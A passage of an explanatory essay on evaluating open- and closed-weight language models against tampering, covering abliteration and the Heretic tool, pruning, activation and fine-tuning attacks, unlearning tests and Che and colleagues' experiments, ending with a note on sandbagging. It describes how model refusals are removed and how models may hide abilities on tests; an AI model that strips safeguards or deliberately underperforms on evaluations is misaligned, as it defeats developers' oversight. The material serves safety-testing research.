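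The "abliterated" models that Tech Against Terrorism tested had been edited in this way. Heretic, a free program published in November 2025, automates most of the work. It tries different settings to find an edit that reduces refusals while preserving the model's other abilities, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish news report *Yapay zekâ araçlarındaki sansürü kaldıran Heretic'in geliştiricisi evinde ölü bulundu*. The user doesn't need to understand the model's architecture.

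*Guardrails Under Test* warns that the edit can make models perform measurably worse, and that the result is uncertain for the largest models. The question for testers is whether refusals depend on a narrow mechanism that someone can disable without much damage to the rest of the model.

Pruning sets selected weights to zero. Engineers prune models to make them smaller or faster, but an attacker can look for weights that contribute to refusals and little else, and remove them. The pruned weights are $W'=M\odot W$, where $M$ is a matrix of ones and zeros that marks which weights to keep. A suite can use pruning to test whether refusals depend on a small, separable set of weights, and whether someone who only wanted a smaller model might delete some of those weights by mistake.

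An activation attack changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. For example, the attacker might add a fixed list of numbers to the activations at one layer. Subtracting the refusal direction from the activations has nearly the same effect as editing it out of the weights, but the attacker has to do it every time the model runs.

An embedding attack changes the activations at the very start, where the model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. An ordinary chatbot user can only produce the embeddings of real text, but someone who controls the program running the model can choose any numbers and adjust them gradually until a harmful answer becomes likely. In TamperBench, this attack had fairly mild effects on models with seven or eight billion weights.

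### Is refusal training shallow?

Because these attacks are easy, many researchers suspect that refusal training is shallow. On this view, a model keeps nearly everything it learned in pre-training, and safety training adds a small change that steers it towards refusing. An attacker then only has to reverse that change.

Qi and colleagues note that developers use thousands or even millions of examples for safety training, but fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to undo much of it. On Llama 2, that attack took only five gradient steps. They conclude that the safety training had made "relatively surface-level changes" to the model.

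The edits to refusal directions are more direct evidence, because they show where part of the weakness is. Hossain and colleagues cite *Refusal in language models is mediated by a single direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and others. If removing one direction out of thousands stops most refusals, the refusals depended on something very narrow. The model may still recognise harm in many ways that all feed into one signal to refuse, which the edit cuts off.

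TamperBench also compares models before and after their later stages of training. After the worst attack on each, the finished version of Alibaba's Qwen3 4B scored 0.85 for harmfulness and the version without the later training scored 0.89, so the later training made little lasting difference to the worst case. With Meta's Llama 3 models, the finished versions were usually slightly more harmful after attack than the unfinished ones, apparently because they gave better answers once they complied.

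*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in work on pre-training data. Removing material about a whole field of science can make a model resist tampering for longer, but filtering to change a simpler tendency, such as toxicity or a readiness to refuse, doesn't seem to give lasting protection. This fits the idea that knowledge is harder to change than willingness. The evidence is mixed even for knowledge, though, since filtering did little when OpenAI tried it on gpt-oss.

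But fine-tuning can change other behaviour cheaply too, so a cheap attack doesn't prove that refusals are unusually shallow. In July 2026, Digital Trends reported on an experiment by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University. She trained an open-weight model on ten poisoned examples, and it began reliably writing code that would let an attacker run commands on somebody else's computer. The attack took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were even easier to compromise. She wasn't removing refusals, and the model had presumably learned to write sound code from a huge amount of data.

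Refusals are also easy to restore. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 refusals in with 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training was 23%, compared with 91.8% without the refusals. So the ten-example result may reflect how easily fine-tuning changes almost any behavior. Showing that refusals are especially weak would require comparing them with other behaviors that developers trained just as hard. The single-direction result is better evidence for shallowness, because it concerns how the model produces refusals and not just how quickly training removes them.

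Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so that a defence can only make the attack take more work. If they're right, a suite should measure that work as well as whether the attack eventually succeeds.

### Altering open-weight models

In 2023, altering a downloaded model still took some knowledge of machine learning. Since then, it has become much easier for people without that knowledge to remove a model's refusals.

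The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* reports that the Financial Times used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, said he had altered Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google replied that every open model faces this problem, and that it tests its models thoroughly before launch. These tests matter more if a developer expects people to remove the refusals, because the main safeguard left is then the limits of the model's capabilities.

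The newspaper's test shows that the refusals were removed quickly, but gives little evidence of how good the answers were. *Guardrails Under Test* better shows how completely refusals can be removed. Tech Against Terrorism included two altered models in its pilot, and they complied with 89% and 100% of its requests. The testers made each request only once, without a jailbreak.

Ready-made altered models have also multiplied. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from 2026, found more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliterated models also outnumbered models with safeguards removed in other ways, according to a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha.

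Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had made more than 3,500 models with Heretic and had downloaded them 13 million times. By the end of November 2026 his figure was over 100 million downloads on Hugging Face alone, according to Head Topics' *Heretic-Entwickler Philipp Emanuel Weidmann ist tot*, a summary of a German news report. Both download figures are his own, and they don't measure how many people use the models, since one person can download several versions and automated systems can download the same one repeatedly. Weidmann archived the project on 28 November, the day before his death, and left its future to its users, but the thousands of models they had already made didn't depend on him.

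WXXI News found only anecdotal evidence of what people do with altered models. Some users said they made pornography with them. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, and a user of a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to someone who wanted to make scam calls. Altered models also have legitimate uses, including cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. Weidmann defended Heretic on the grounds that a few large companies had too much power to decide what a model may discuss, and that unrestricted models should not be available only to the powerful.

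A user may not need a computer that can run the model. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that hosts models with their refusals removed, including a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3, and lets customers use them through a web page. The company markets the service to cybersecurity teams, and had not yet introduced robust identity checks when the article was written. Customers can only send prompts, but the model that receives them has already been through a weight attack. Anyone assessing an open-weight model therefore can't assume that only people with technical skill will get past its refusals.

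A model's size still limits who can attack its weights. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3, far too many for a home computer to handle. However, *Guardrails Under Test* reports that somebody had already removed refusals from the previous generation, Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. Once one well-equipped person or company alters and hosts a model of this size, anyone with an account can use it.

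TamperBench became news in late August, when the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) described its models as "leading", though all 21 have at most eight billion weights. Five are versions of one Llama model to which researchers had added experimental defences, and several others are base models, which developers release without the later stages of training. One of the finished models, Mistral 7B Instruct, scored 0.64 out of 1 for harmfulness before any attack, so it had few safeguards for an attack to remove.

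The result probably holds for larger models too. Hossain and colleagues ran a few attacks on models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights, and altered them about as easily. This and the report about Kimi K2 make it unlikely that size alone protects a model's refusals. Some large model may still have a defence that would hold up better, since nobody has run the full set of attacks on the largest models.

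### Fine-tuning through a company's service

A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service can supply training data, and sometimes a way of scoring answers for reinforcement learning. The customer can't edit the weights directly, prune the model or attack its activations.

Companies can screen the training data, but screening was weak when Qi and colleagues tested it. OpenAI's service accepted all 100 of their plainly harmful examples. When the team ran OpenAI's general moderation tool on the same data, it flagged only 17 of the requests and 21 of the answers. GPT-4, given a written rubric, gave all 100 examples the highest harm score. A stricter screen for blatant material was therefore possible even in 2023, though it would have required inspecting customers' private data more closely.

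Attackers can evade screening, and screening can't do much about harmless examples that happen to weaken refusals, because they contain nothing objectionable. To address those, a company has to test the model after training or mix refusals into the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues mixed refusals into the Alpaca dataset, the harmfulness rate of the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

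OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service to most customers. Under its published schedule, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. The schedule doesn't give safety as a reason, so the closure isn't evidence that OpenAI considered the service too dangerous.

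The service already lacked the company's newest models. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer wrote that it offered only versions of GPT-4.1 for training on examples and only o4-mini for reinforcement learning. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, so anyone who fine-tunes one in the last week will have only days to use it.

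After OpenAI's announcement, Tessl, which sells tools for software developers, wrote that business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. The most realistic test of those services is to submit training data as a customer would, then question the resulting model with the company's filters switched on. A developer that fine-tunes its own copy will learn how easily fine-tuning removes the model's refusals, but not whether a customer could remove them through the service.

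### Planning for stolen weights

A closed model that outsiders can't fine-tune may still need weight attacks in its suite, in case somebody steals the weights. The developer has reason to include them even if it thinks theft is unlikely, as long as it thinks a theft could be very harmful and that it couldn't undo one.

The likely attacker is also different when the weights are stolen. Anyone who can steal a leading model's weights and has the machines to run it probably has money and expertise. Such a group might well spend weeks on reinforcement learning for a particular skill, while a casual user of an open model would be content to remove the refusals. A suite that tries only the easiest attacks would underestimate what the thief could do.

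A developer can fairly easily test what a thief could do with stolen weights, because it already has the weights and can attack them in private before release. If those attacks produce a much more dangerous model, the developer has a reason to spend more on protecting the weights, regardless of what the prompt attacks found. After a theft, the developer could use the same tests only to estimate how much harm to expect.

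## What do weight attacks reveal about a model that outsiders can only prompt?

When outsiders can only prompt a closed model, weight attacks are useful mainly as a warning about prompts that nobody has found yet.

Che and colleagues tested this idea on dozens of small models, and their results partly support it. Fine-tuning nearly always obtained at least as much as the best prompt attack, so it gave a cautious estimate of what prompts could obtain. But it often obtained far more, and it poorly predicted which models were most vulnerable to prompts.

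### Why prompt attacks give only a lower bound

Let $h(x)$ be the harmfulness of a model's answer to the prompt $x$. Let $X$ be the set of all possible prompts and $T$ the much smaller set that the testers tried. Then

$$\max_{x\in T}h(x)\;\le\;\max_{x\in X}h(x).$$

The left side is the worst behaviour the testers found, and the right side is the worst that any prompt could produce. More testing can raise the left side, but unless it reaches the top of the scale, the testers can't tell how close it is to the right side.

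They can't try every prompt either. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $100{,}000^{20}=10^{100}$ strings of just 20 tokens, while the observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ particles. Many real prompts are thousands of tokens long.

The gap between weight attacks and prompt attacks matters most for models that do well, such as Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which resisted most of the automated attacks in the 2026 red-team study. It matters little for a model that already fails on every request.

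Che and colleagues argue that a model that withstands weight attacks should have some margin against unknown prompts, because someone who can change a model's weights has more power than someone who can only prompt it. They borrow this reasoning from safety engineering. Engineers can't foresee every load on a building, so they design it to withstand several times the load they expect.

The analogy is a little too generous, though. A floor that holds ten tonnes will also hold two, but fine-tuning changes the model itself, which is more like sawing through some of the floor's beams before loading it. If the floor still holds, its owner can be very confident in it, but a collapse doesn't show whether the intact floor would have held a crowd. An experiment is therefore needed to find out whether weight attacks are a good substitute for unknown prompts.

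### The experiment on 65 models

All 65 models in the main experiment are versions of Llama 3 8B trained to lose their knowledge of hazardous biology. Che and colleagues made 64 of them by training with eight unlearning methods and saving eight copies at regular intervals for each method. Other researchers had already published the remaining model. Because some copies were saved early in training and others late, the models vary a good deal in how much they had unlearned.

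The team measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. They also had to check that unlearning had not ruined the model in other ways, so they gave each one an unlearning score:

$$S=\frac{(b-b')-(u-u')}{b-0.25}.$$

Here $b$ and $b'$ are the scores on the biology test before and after unlearning, and $u$ and $u'$ are the corresponding scores for general ability. $S$ is 1 for a model that guesses on hazardous biology but keeps its general ability, and 0 for the original model. With the most successful method, the biology score fell from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability fell by about 0.01, so $S=(0.44-0.01)/0.45\approx 0.96$.

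The team then ran five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on every model. Two of the prompt attacks, including GCG, use the model's gradients to search for effective text. A third searches for text to which the model assigns high probability, a fourth has a second language model propose text and try to improve it, and the fifth is a passage the team wrote by hand. The tampering attacks alter the embeddings, alter the activations at a later layer, prune the weights, fine-tune on harmless general text, and fine-tune on biology papers in two ways, with LoRA or by adjusting every weight.

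The table gives results for each method's copy with the best unlearning score. The last three columns show scores on the biology test.

| Unlearning method | What it does | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient difference | Makes the model worse at predicting hazardous text but not other text | 25% | 27% | 67% |
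| RMU | Disturbs the model's activations on hazardous text | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | Does the same while attacking the activations during training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Representation noising | Makes activations on hazardous text resemble random noise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Erasure of language memory | Trains the model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject | 24% | 38% | 71% |
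| Representation rerouting | Sends activations on hazardous text in an unrelated direction | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Tamper attack resistance | Trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| Pullback and project | Removes the parts of the activations that hazardous answers most depend on | 31% | 32% | 64% |

On average, these eight models scored 29 percentage points higher after the best tampering attack than after the best prompt attack. The tamper attack resistance model appears to have held up well, but it could barely write, scoring 0.12 on a test of written answers, compared with 0.78 for the original model. The gradient difference model was nearly as bad, at 0.13.

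The fine-tuning attacks also took little compute. GCG required between 5,120 and 25,600 runs of the model, though these runs varied in length. Che and colleagues report that all their fine-tuning took 16 steps or fewer, but their list of settings includes four fine-tuning runs of 25 or 50 steps, so some of the recovery may have taken more steps than they report. Their most striking result doesn't depend on those four runs, because it used a single step of fine-tuning on 64 passages, which raised the biology score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The passages came from papers on non-hazardous biology, which makes it less likely that the attack simply taught the model the answers.

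### Fine-tuning as a cautious estimate

Che and colleagues compared the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks with the best of the five prompt attacks on each of the 65 models. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of them.

The five prompt attacks were well known, so team members connected with the UK AI Security Institute also ran the institute's private prompt attack, which most of the team never saw. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. This result is probably more realistic, since developers worry about attacks they don't know, and the five exceptions are a reason not to rely on the first figure.

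The rules of the experiment also favoured fine-tuning. Each prompt attack had to use a single piece of text that would help with any biology question. The rule was reasonable because a search tailored to one multiple-choice question might just find text that makes the model answer "B". But a real attacker can write a different prompt for each request and revise it after every reply. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks did far better than fixed ones against some defences, and similar attacks might have beaten fine-tuning more often.

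Che and colleagues also mostly tested models with suppressed knowledge to recover. The one exception in the table is the original model, on which the best prompt beat the best tampering attack, 75% to 71%. The difference is small, but it makes sense that fine-tuning has less of an advantage when nobody has suppressed the knowledge.

### Why the estimate is not an upper bound

One version of the paper's appendix describes fine-tuning as an empirical upper bound on what prompts can achieve. Because the bound is only empirical, a prompt might still recover more than 40% of a dangerous ability even if fine-tuning recovers only 40%. The published abstract by Che and colleagues uses a better phrase, "conservative estimates".

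Let $v^*$ be the most that any prompt could obtain from the model, and $u^*$ the most that any fine-tuning could obtain. An attacker with unlimited data and computing time could in principle train the model to answer a plain request in the way that the best prompt would have made it answer. So $v^*\le u^*$. But testers don't know $u^*$. They know only $\hat u$, what their own short attack obtained, which gives

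$$v^*\le u^*\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat u\le u^*.$$

Both $v^*$ and $\hat u$ are at most $u^*$, but either could be the larger. A weak or badly chosen fine-tuning attack can easily obtain less than a good prompt. If testers raised the budget until $\hat u$ was close to $u^*$, they would have a true bound on $v^*$, but probably a useless one, because enough training could teach the model almost anything.

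How far to trust this observed pattern depends partly on how many independent cases support it, and there are fewer than 65. Copies saved a short time apart during the same training run are very similar, and Che and colleagues say that their data points are not independent. Suppose we count each of the eight unlearning methods as one case and assume that fine-tuning won all eight. At 95% confidence, that would still be consistent with fine-tuning losing for as many as 31% of methods, since $0.69^8\approx 0.05$. This calculation is rough, but the evidence is much less certain than 64 out of 65 makes it sound.

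### Can weight attacks predict which models are vulnerable?

A cautious estimate can be useful even if it is far too high. But developers also want to know which of two models a new prompt is more likely to break, and weight attacks can help predict that only if their results correlate with those of prompt attacks.

Weight attacks don't always show which of two models better resists prompt attacks. In the table, the best prompt attack got 34% from the RMU model and 28% from the representation rerouting model, so the rerouting model looks safer. The best tampering attack reversed that order, getting 57% from the RMU model and 66% from the rerouting model.

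Che and colleagues measured how much each of 11 attacks increased a model's biology score, then used principal component analysis to look for a few combinations of attacks that accounted for most of the differences between all 65 models. One combination would be enough if every attack exploited the same general weakness, while all 11 would be needed if the attacks had nothing in common. Three combinations accounted for 89% of the differences. In the 2025 talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper took this as some evidence that different attacks exploit the same internal mechanisms.

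The 89% is weaker evidence of a link between prompts and fine-tuning than it appears. The prompt attacks' results correlated with one another at between 0.78 and 0.97, so roughly one combination could have summarized them whatever the tampering attacks' results were. The most important combination mainly separated the two biology fine-tuning attacks from everything else.

The milder tampering attacks resembled the prompt attacks more closely. Pruning, fine-tuning on harmless text, and altering the embeddings or activations all tended to work best on the models most vulnerable to prompt attacks. The success of pruning and harmless fine-tuning also correlated with that of the institute's private attack, though less strongly. So the attacks that give the most cautious estimate are not the best ones for ranking models, and a suite for a closed model probably needs both kinds.

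The team also tried to predict, from the results of a few other attacks, how well the best prompt attack would do on each model. They tested each prediction on models from an unlearning method they had left out of the calculation. With four prompt attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.77. It rose to 0.83 when they allowed tampering attacks among the four.

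Some of that improvement could be luck. According to the appendix, the team chose the best set of four predictors from all those available. With one prompt attack set aside at a time, the other five give only five possible sets. Adding the six tampering attacks gives 330. The best of 330 sets will usually look better than the best of five, even if the extra attacks carry little information. Tampering results were also consistently helpful only for predicting how well the best prompt attack would do, not how well prompt attacks would do on average.

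The predictions were even weaker when the subject matter changed. Scores on the institute's own test of hazardous biology had a correlation of 0.64 with WMDP-Bio scores. After Che and colleagues controlled for this correlation, the results of most tampering attacks predicted little about the models' scores on the institute's test. A developer who fine-tunes a model on one set of questions may therefore learn something about new attacks on those questions, but much less about other questions.

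### The experiment on refusals

In the refusal experiment, Che and colleagues scored the answers with the StrongREJECT judge. They tested eight models trained to refuse, and on these fine-tuning always did at least as well as the five standard prompt attacks. They also tested an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, which its makers had trained to comply with everything.

A prompt attack did better than fine-tuning on the uncensored model. That model already complied with most requests, so fine-tuning could add little, much as with the original model in the biology experiment.

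The team found no clear correlation between tampering and prompt attacks, but with only nine models, the experiment is weak evidence either way. A correlation would have to be above about 0.67 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and a measured correlation of 0.5 would be consistent with a true value anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.87. Three combinations of attacks accounted for 96% of the variation, but this isn't very surprising, because eight combinations are always enough to account for all the variation among nine models.

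Cascade, the multi-turn attack from Haize Labs, is the clearest counterexample to the idea of an upper bound, because fine-tuning did not generally do better than Cascade. Encouragingly, tampering tended to work best on the models that Cascade broke most often, but that correlation rests on the same nine models. Cascade holds a conversation with the model, while the team asked each fine-tuned model for its answer in a single message. A fair comparison might have used Cascade on the fine-tuned models as well.

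### Do prompts and fine-tuning exploit the same weakness?

Che and colleagues warn that prompts and tampering may work through different mechanisms, citing *No Two Devils Alike*, a 2024 paper by Leong, Cheng and others on the mechanisms of fine-tuning attacks. If the mechanisms do differ, the pattern on these 65 models could disappear on models with a different kind of safeguard.

Representation rerouting shows how this could happen. It trains the model to divert its activations into a useless state whenever a hazardous subject comes up. An outsider has to discuss the subject without triggering the diversion, and the five prompt attacks gained just two points. Fine-tuning can weaken the diversion itself, and tampering gained 40 points. Some other prompt might also gain 40. Or every prompt about the subject may trigger the diversion, in which case the tampering score accurately measures what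 fine-tuning can extract but overstates what prompting can. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because nobody knows the best prompt.

Casper believes that safety training is shallow and leaves a model's harmful abilities in place, so either an unforeseen prompt or a change to the weights can bring them out. He cites several studies in which fine-tuning drew out harmful abilities at least as well as any other method, even abilities that would otherwise appear only in response to a secret trigger. He concludes that a closed model's resistance to fine-tuning on a few examples could be the basis of a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy.

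### The dispute over closed models

The strongest reason to doubt that weight attacks reveal much about such a model is that nearly every model fails them. In the refusal experiment, fine-tuning broke the refusals of every model that had them, and each of the 21 models in TamperBench was vulnerable to at least one attack. We learn little about a particular model from a test that almost every model fails.

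Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that some undiscovered prompt would break its new model. Suppose also that fine-tuning breaks every model with such a weakness, and 95% of the models without one. The developer fine-tunes its model, and the refusals disappear. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the dangerous prompt exists is now

$$\frac{0.30}{0.30+0.70\times 0.95}\approx 0.31.$$

The developer learns almost nothing from a weight attack about what users can make the model do with prompts. It may even end up worse off if it responds to the result by spending money on tamper resistance, because its users can't change the weights and stronger filters around the model would contain them better.

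The same example also supports part of Casper's position. If the model had withstood the fine-tuning, the chance of a dangerous prompt would have fallen from 30% to zero. Real tests are never that conclusive, but a pass could be strong evidence of safety even if a failure is very weak evidence of danger. However, almost no model passes. According to Casper, the best resistance available in April 2025 lasted for only dozens of fine-tuning examples, so developers could not yet write the kind of safety case he describes.

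Supporters of weight attacks can reply that these tests can measure how resistant a model is, not just whether it passes. Testers can count the training steps or examples needed to restore a given amount of the harmful behaviour, or fix the amount of training and measure how much of the behaviour returns. The models in the biology experiment would all fail a pass-or-fail test, since even the most resistant one gained eight points. But their scores after the best tampering attack ranged from 36% to 71%, and one training step restored more than 25 points for some methods but not others.

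This reply answers half of the objection, because graded results can separate models that would all fail a simple test. They help with a closed model only if the grades also track vulnerability to prompts, and Che and colleagues did not test whether models that take more steps to break are harder to jailbreak. The RMU and representation rerouting models are a reason to be careful, because the one that resisted tampering better was easier to break with prompts. Some of the spread in scores also comes from models that could hardly write, so testers have to check general ability before they treat a low score as resistance.

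More data could settle much of this. Testers could record how many fine-tuning steps it takes to break each of many models, then attack the same models with new prompts that nobody involved in the fine-tuning had seen, as the UK institute did on a small scale. Che and colleagues have released 64 of their models, so other researchers can test them with new prompt attacks and check whether the old fine-tuning results still look like cautious estimates.

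Results from those models can't show whether the pattern holds for much larger ones, which is what the developers of leading closed models need to know. Hossain and colleagues attacked larger models, but their results don't settle the question either, because TamperBench has no prompt attacks for comparison.

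## Does fine-tuning uncover an ability or teach it?

A model that does well on a hazardous biology test after fine-tuning may have had the ability to answer the questions before, or it may have learned the answers from the attacker's examples. Enough training can teach a model almost anything, so a high score after a long attack may reflect the attacker's training data more than the model's earlier abilities.

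The difference matters most for closed models, because no prompt can extract facts that only the testers' private copy has learned. With open weights, attackers can end up with a dangerous model either way, but teaching the ability can cost far more than uncovering it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that the WMDP tests and accompanying text collections cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker who only has to bring out what a model already knows may need no text on the subject.

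### Testing on facts the attacker left out

One way to rule out teaching is to fine-tune on some facts and test on others. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, based an attack on this idea.

They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has unlearned the year in which the World Health Organization was founded. If the information is really gone, then apart from random variation the weights would be the same whether the right answer was 1948 or 1949. In symbols,

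$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0,$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $U(\theta)$ stands for the weights after unlearning, and $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about the other. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use an attack to estimate it.

In one test, researchers divide a set of facts into five groups of 157 and make a model unlearn all of them. Then they fine-tune it on four groups and test it on the fifth. They choose facts that are nearly independent, so knowing the date of one event doesn't help the model guess the date of another. If the score on the fifth group rises, the fine-tuning can't have supplied those answers, so it probably weakened whatever was hiding the whole set.

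Deeb and Roger tried this mainly on Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference, and training on wrong answers. The facts were dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They measured success with a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{unlearned model's score after retraining}}{\text{original model's score after the same retraining}}.$$

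The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets of facts. The original model also gets the retraining, so any benefit from practising the test format should largely cancel out. But the formula doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scores 60% and the unlearned one 53%, the recovery rate is 88%. On a four-choice test, where guessing scores 25%, the attack has restored only 28 of the 35 points above chance, or 80%.

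The fourth set of facts consisted of randomly generated names and birthdays, which no model could have seen before. Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned these birthdays, and its best score on the ones left out of the retraining was 31.2%. That is about six points above guessing, and some of the difference may be luck, since they picked the highest score from several runs.

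Deeb and Roger also taught the birthdays to a model by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them. The attack mostly failed against two of the three unlearning methods, with recovery rates below 35%, not far above what guessing would give. The third method, RMU, still seemed only to hide the information. The attack had appeared to work in an earlier version of the experiment, which mistakenly gave some names two different birthdays. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, Deeb and Roger explain that a reviewer's comment led them to find the error and rerun the test.

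The corrected result makes the method more credible, because an attack that always succeeded couldn't distinguish hidden facts from missing ones. It also suggests that researchers shouldn't test unlearning only on facts they have just taught. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a short fine-tuning run are much easier to remove than those learned in pre-training.

Deeb and Roger's attack can still miss knowledge. It relies on one mechanism hiding many facts, so that retraining on some of them exposes the others. If each fact were hidden in a different place, the attack might fail even though all the facts were still in the weights. Deeb and Roger tested a milder version of this by making a model hide some people's birthdays but not others'. Its score on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. But they built that model themselves, and a more natural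 case could be harder.

The method also doesn't suit skills. Programming, for example, can't easily be divided into independent facts, so training on some programming problems will help with others even if the model has no hidden programming ability. Another approach is to look inside the model. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* does this with a two-layer network whose stored knowledge researchers can read directly, but nobody can yet do the same with a large language model.

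### Attacking a model that never learned the subject

As a control, testers can also run the same attack on a model that lacks knowledge of the subject. Any ability this model gains must come from the fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* is mainly about a defence, but it gives the best example of this control.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on an ordinary collection of text and others on the same collection with documents that seemed to concern hazardous biology filtered out. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

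The team then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology, which took 10,000 steps and about 17 hours on two high-end graphics cards. The filtered models resisted the attack far longer than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pre-training. If a model without the knowledge learns this slowly, a suppressed model that recovers within a few dozen steps probably isn't learning the subject from scratch.

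Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text gave an even clearer comparison. Some of the team's models had learned about hazardous biology and then undergone circuit breaking, the method that the earlier biology experiment called representation rerouting. Their scores on hazardous biology rose quickly, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Since the filtered models learned nothing about the subject from this text, the circuit-broken models probably didn't either, so they must have kept their earlier knowledge.

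The size of the attack matters too, because a small one can't teach much. O'Brien and colleagues compared earlier attempts to extract hazardous biology through fine-tuning, and found that the longest runs in each study ranged from 8 steps to 3,000. Eight steps on 15 examples can hardly teach a model biology. One study used over 54,000 examples, and with that much data testers can't rule out teaching unless they also run the attack on a model that lacks the knowledge. Limiting examples and steps therefore makes a high score easier to interpret but a low score harder, because a short attack may have failed to uncover an ability the model had.

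A score can also rise because the model has become better at taking tests. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. Three other language models correctly answered 405 of the 1,273 questions when shown only the choices. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions, and on the rest the ordinary model scored 43% and the filtered models 34% to 35%. They also fine-tuned one ordinary and one filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions with the hazardous biology removed. Both gained about two points, so the filtered model's low score wasn't due to unfamiliarity with the format.

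One of their failed experiments shows that a higher score can be misleading. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers to make the facts wrong, then trained models on the rewritten papers, hoping to make true biology harder to teach. But the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that biological-sounding text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the test. If so, the higher scores reflected neither hidden knowledge nor newly taught facts.

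The filtered models may not have completely lacked the knowledge either, since they still scored well above 25%. Remaining shortcuts may explain some of that score. A filter could also miss relevant documents, and Casper and colleagues ask whether a model might infer dangerous knowledge from harmless text that a filter lets through. Any knowledge left in the control model makes it a poorer guide to what training alone can teach.

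A model can also help with a subject it doesn't know. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it well. No defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. A model that does badly after fine-tuning alone might therefore still be useful to someone who can give it the right documents.

Pre-training models that lack the knowledge being tested is expensive. The computing contract for all the pre-training in *Deep Ignorance* cost $476,000, and the resulting models were weaker than others of their size. To make such a version of a leading model, its developer would have to train something close to a second copy of it. Invented facts such as random birthdays are a much cheaper substitute, because no model knows them beforehand. Evaluators can use them to measure how much a model gains from practising the test, but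 not how quickly it would learn real biology.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A suppressed model scores 26% on a four-choice test. Testers fine-tune it on some facts about the subject and test it on unrelated ones, and it scores 64%. The same attack takes a control model that never learned the subject from 25% to 31%. The difference between the two gains is

$$(64-26)-(31-25)=38-6=32.$$

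Any model would gain six of the 38 points from this training, perhaps through better test technique or because the facts weren't quite independent. The other 32 seem to come from knowledge the suppressed model already had.

This calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the training would help both models equally if neither had any hidden knowledge. Suppose the training in effect teaches a model 8% of the facts it lacks, raising the control from 25% to 31%. If the suppressed model has hidden knowledge of about half the facts, it has only the other half left to learn, so it gains about 3 points from teaching instead of 6. Hidden knowledge would then account for about 35 points.

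The estimate of 32 points could also be too high. If the suppressed model knows more general biology than the control, it may learn faster. If it gained 12 points from teaching, twice as much as the control, hidden knowledge would account for only 26. In all these cases most of the rise comes from knowledge the model already had, but testers shouldn't report the 32 as exact. They should also choose a control close to the suppressed model in size and general ability.

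### Models that hide what they can do

Developers also use fine-tuning to look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Sandbagging could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. But if fine-tuning raises a model's score, the developer still has to work out whether the model was hiding the ability or learned it during fine-tuning.

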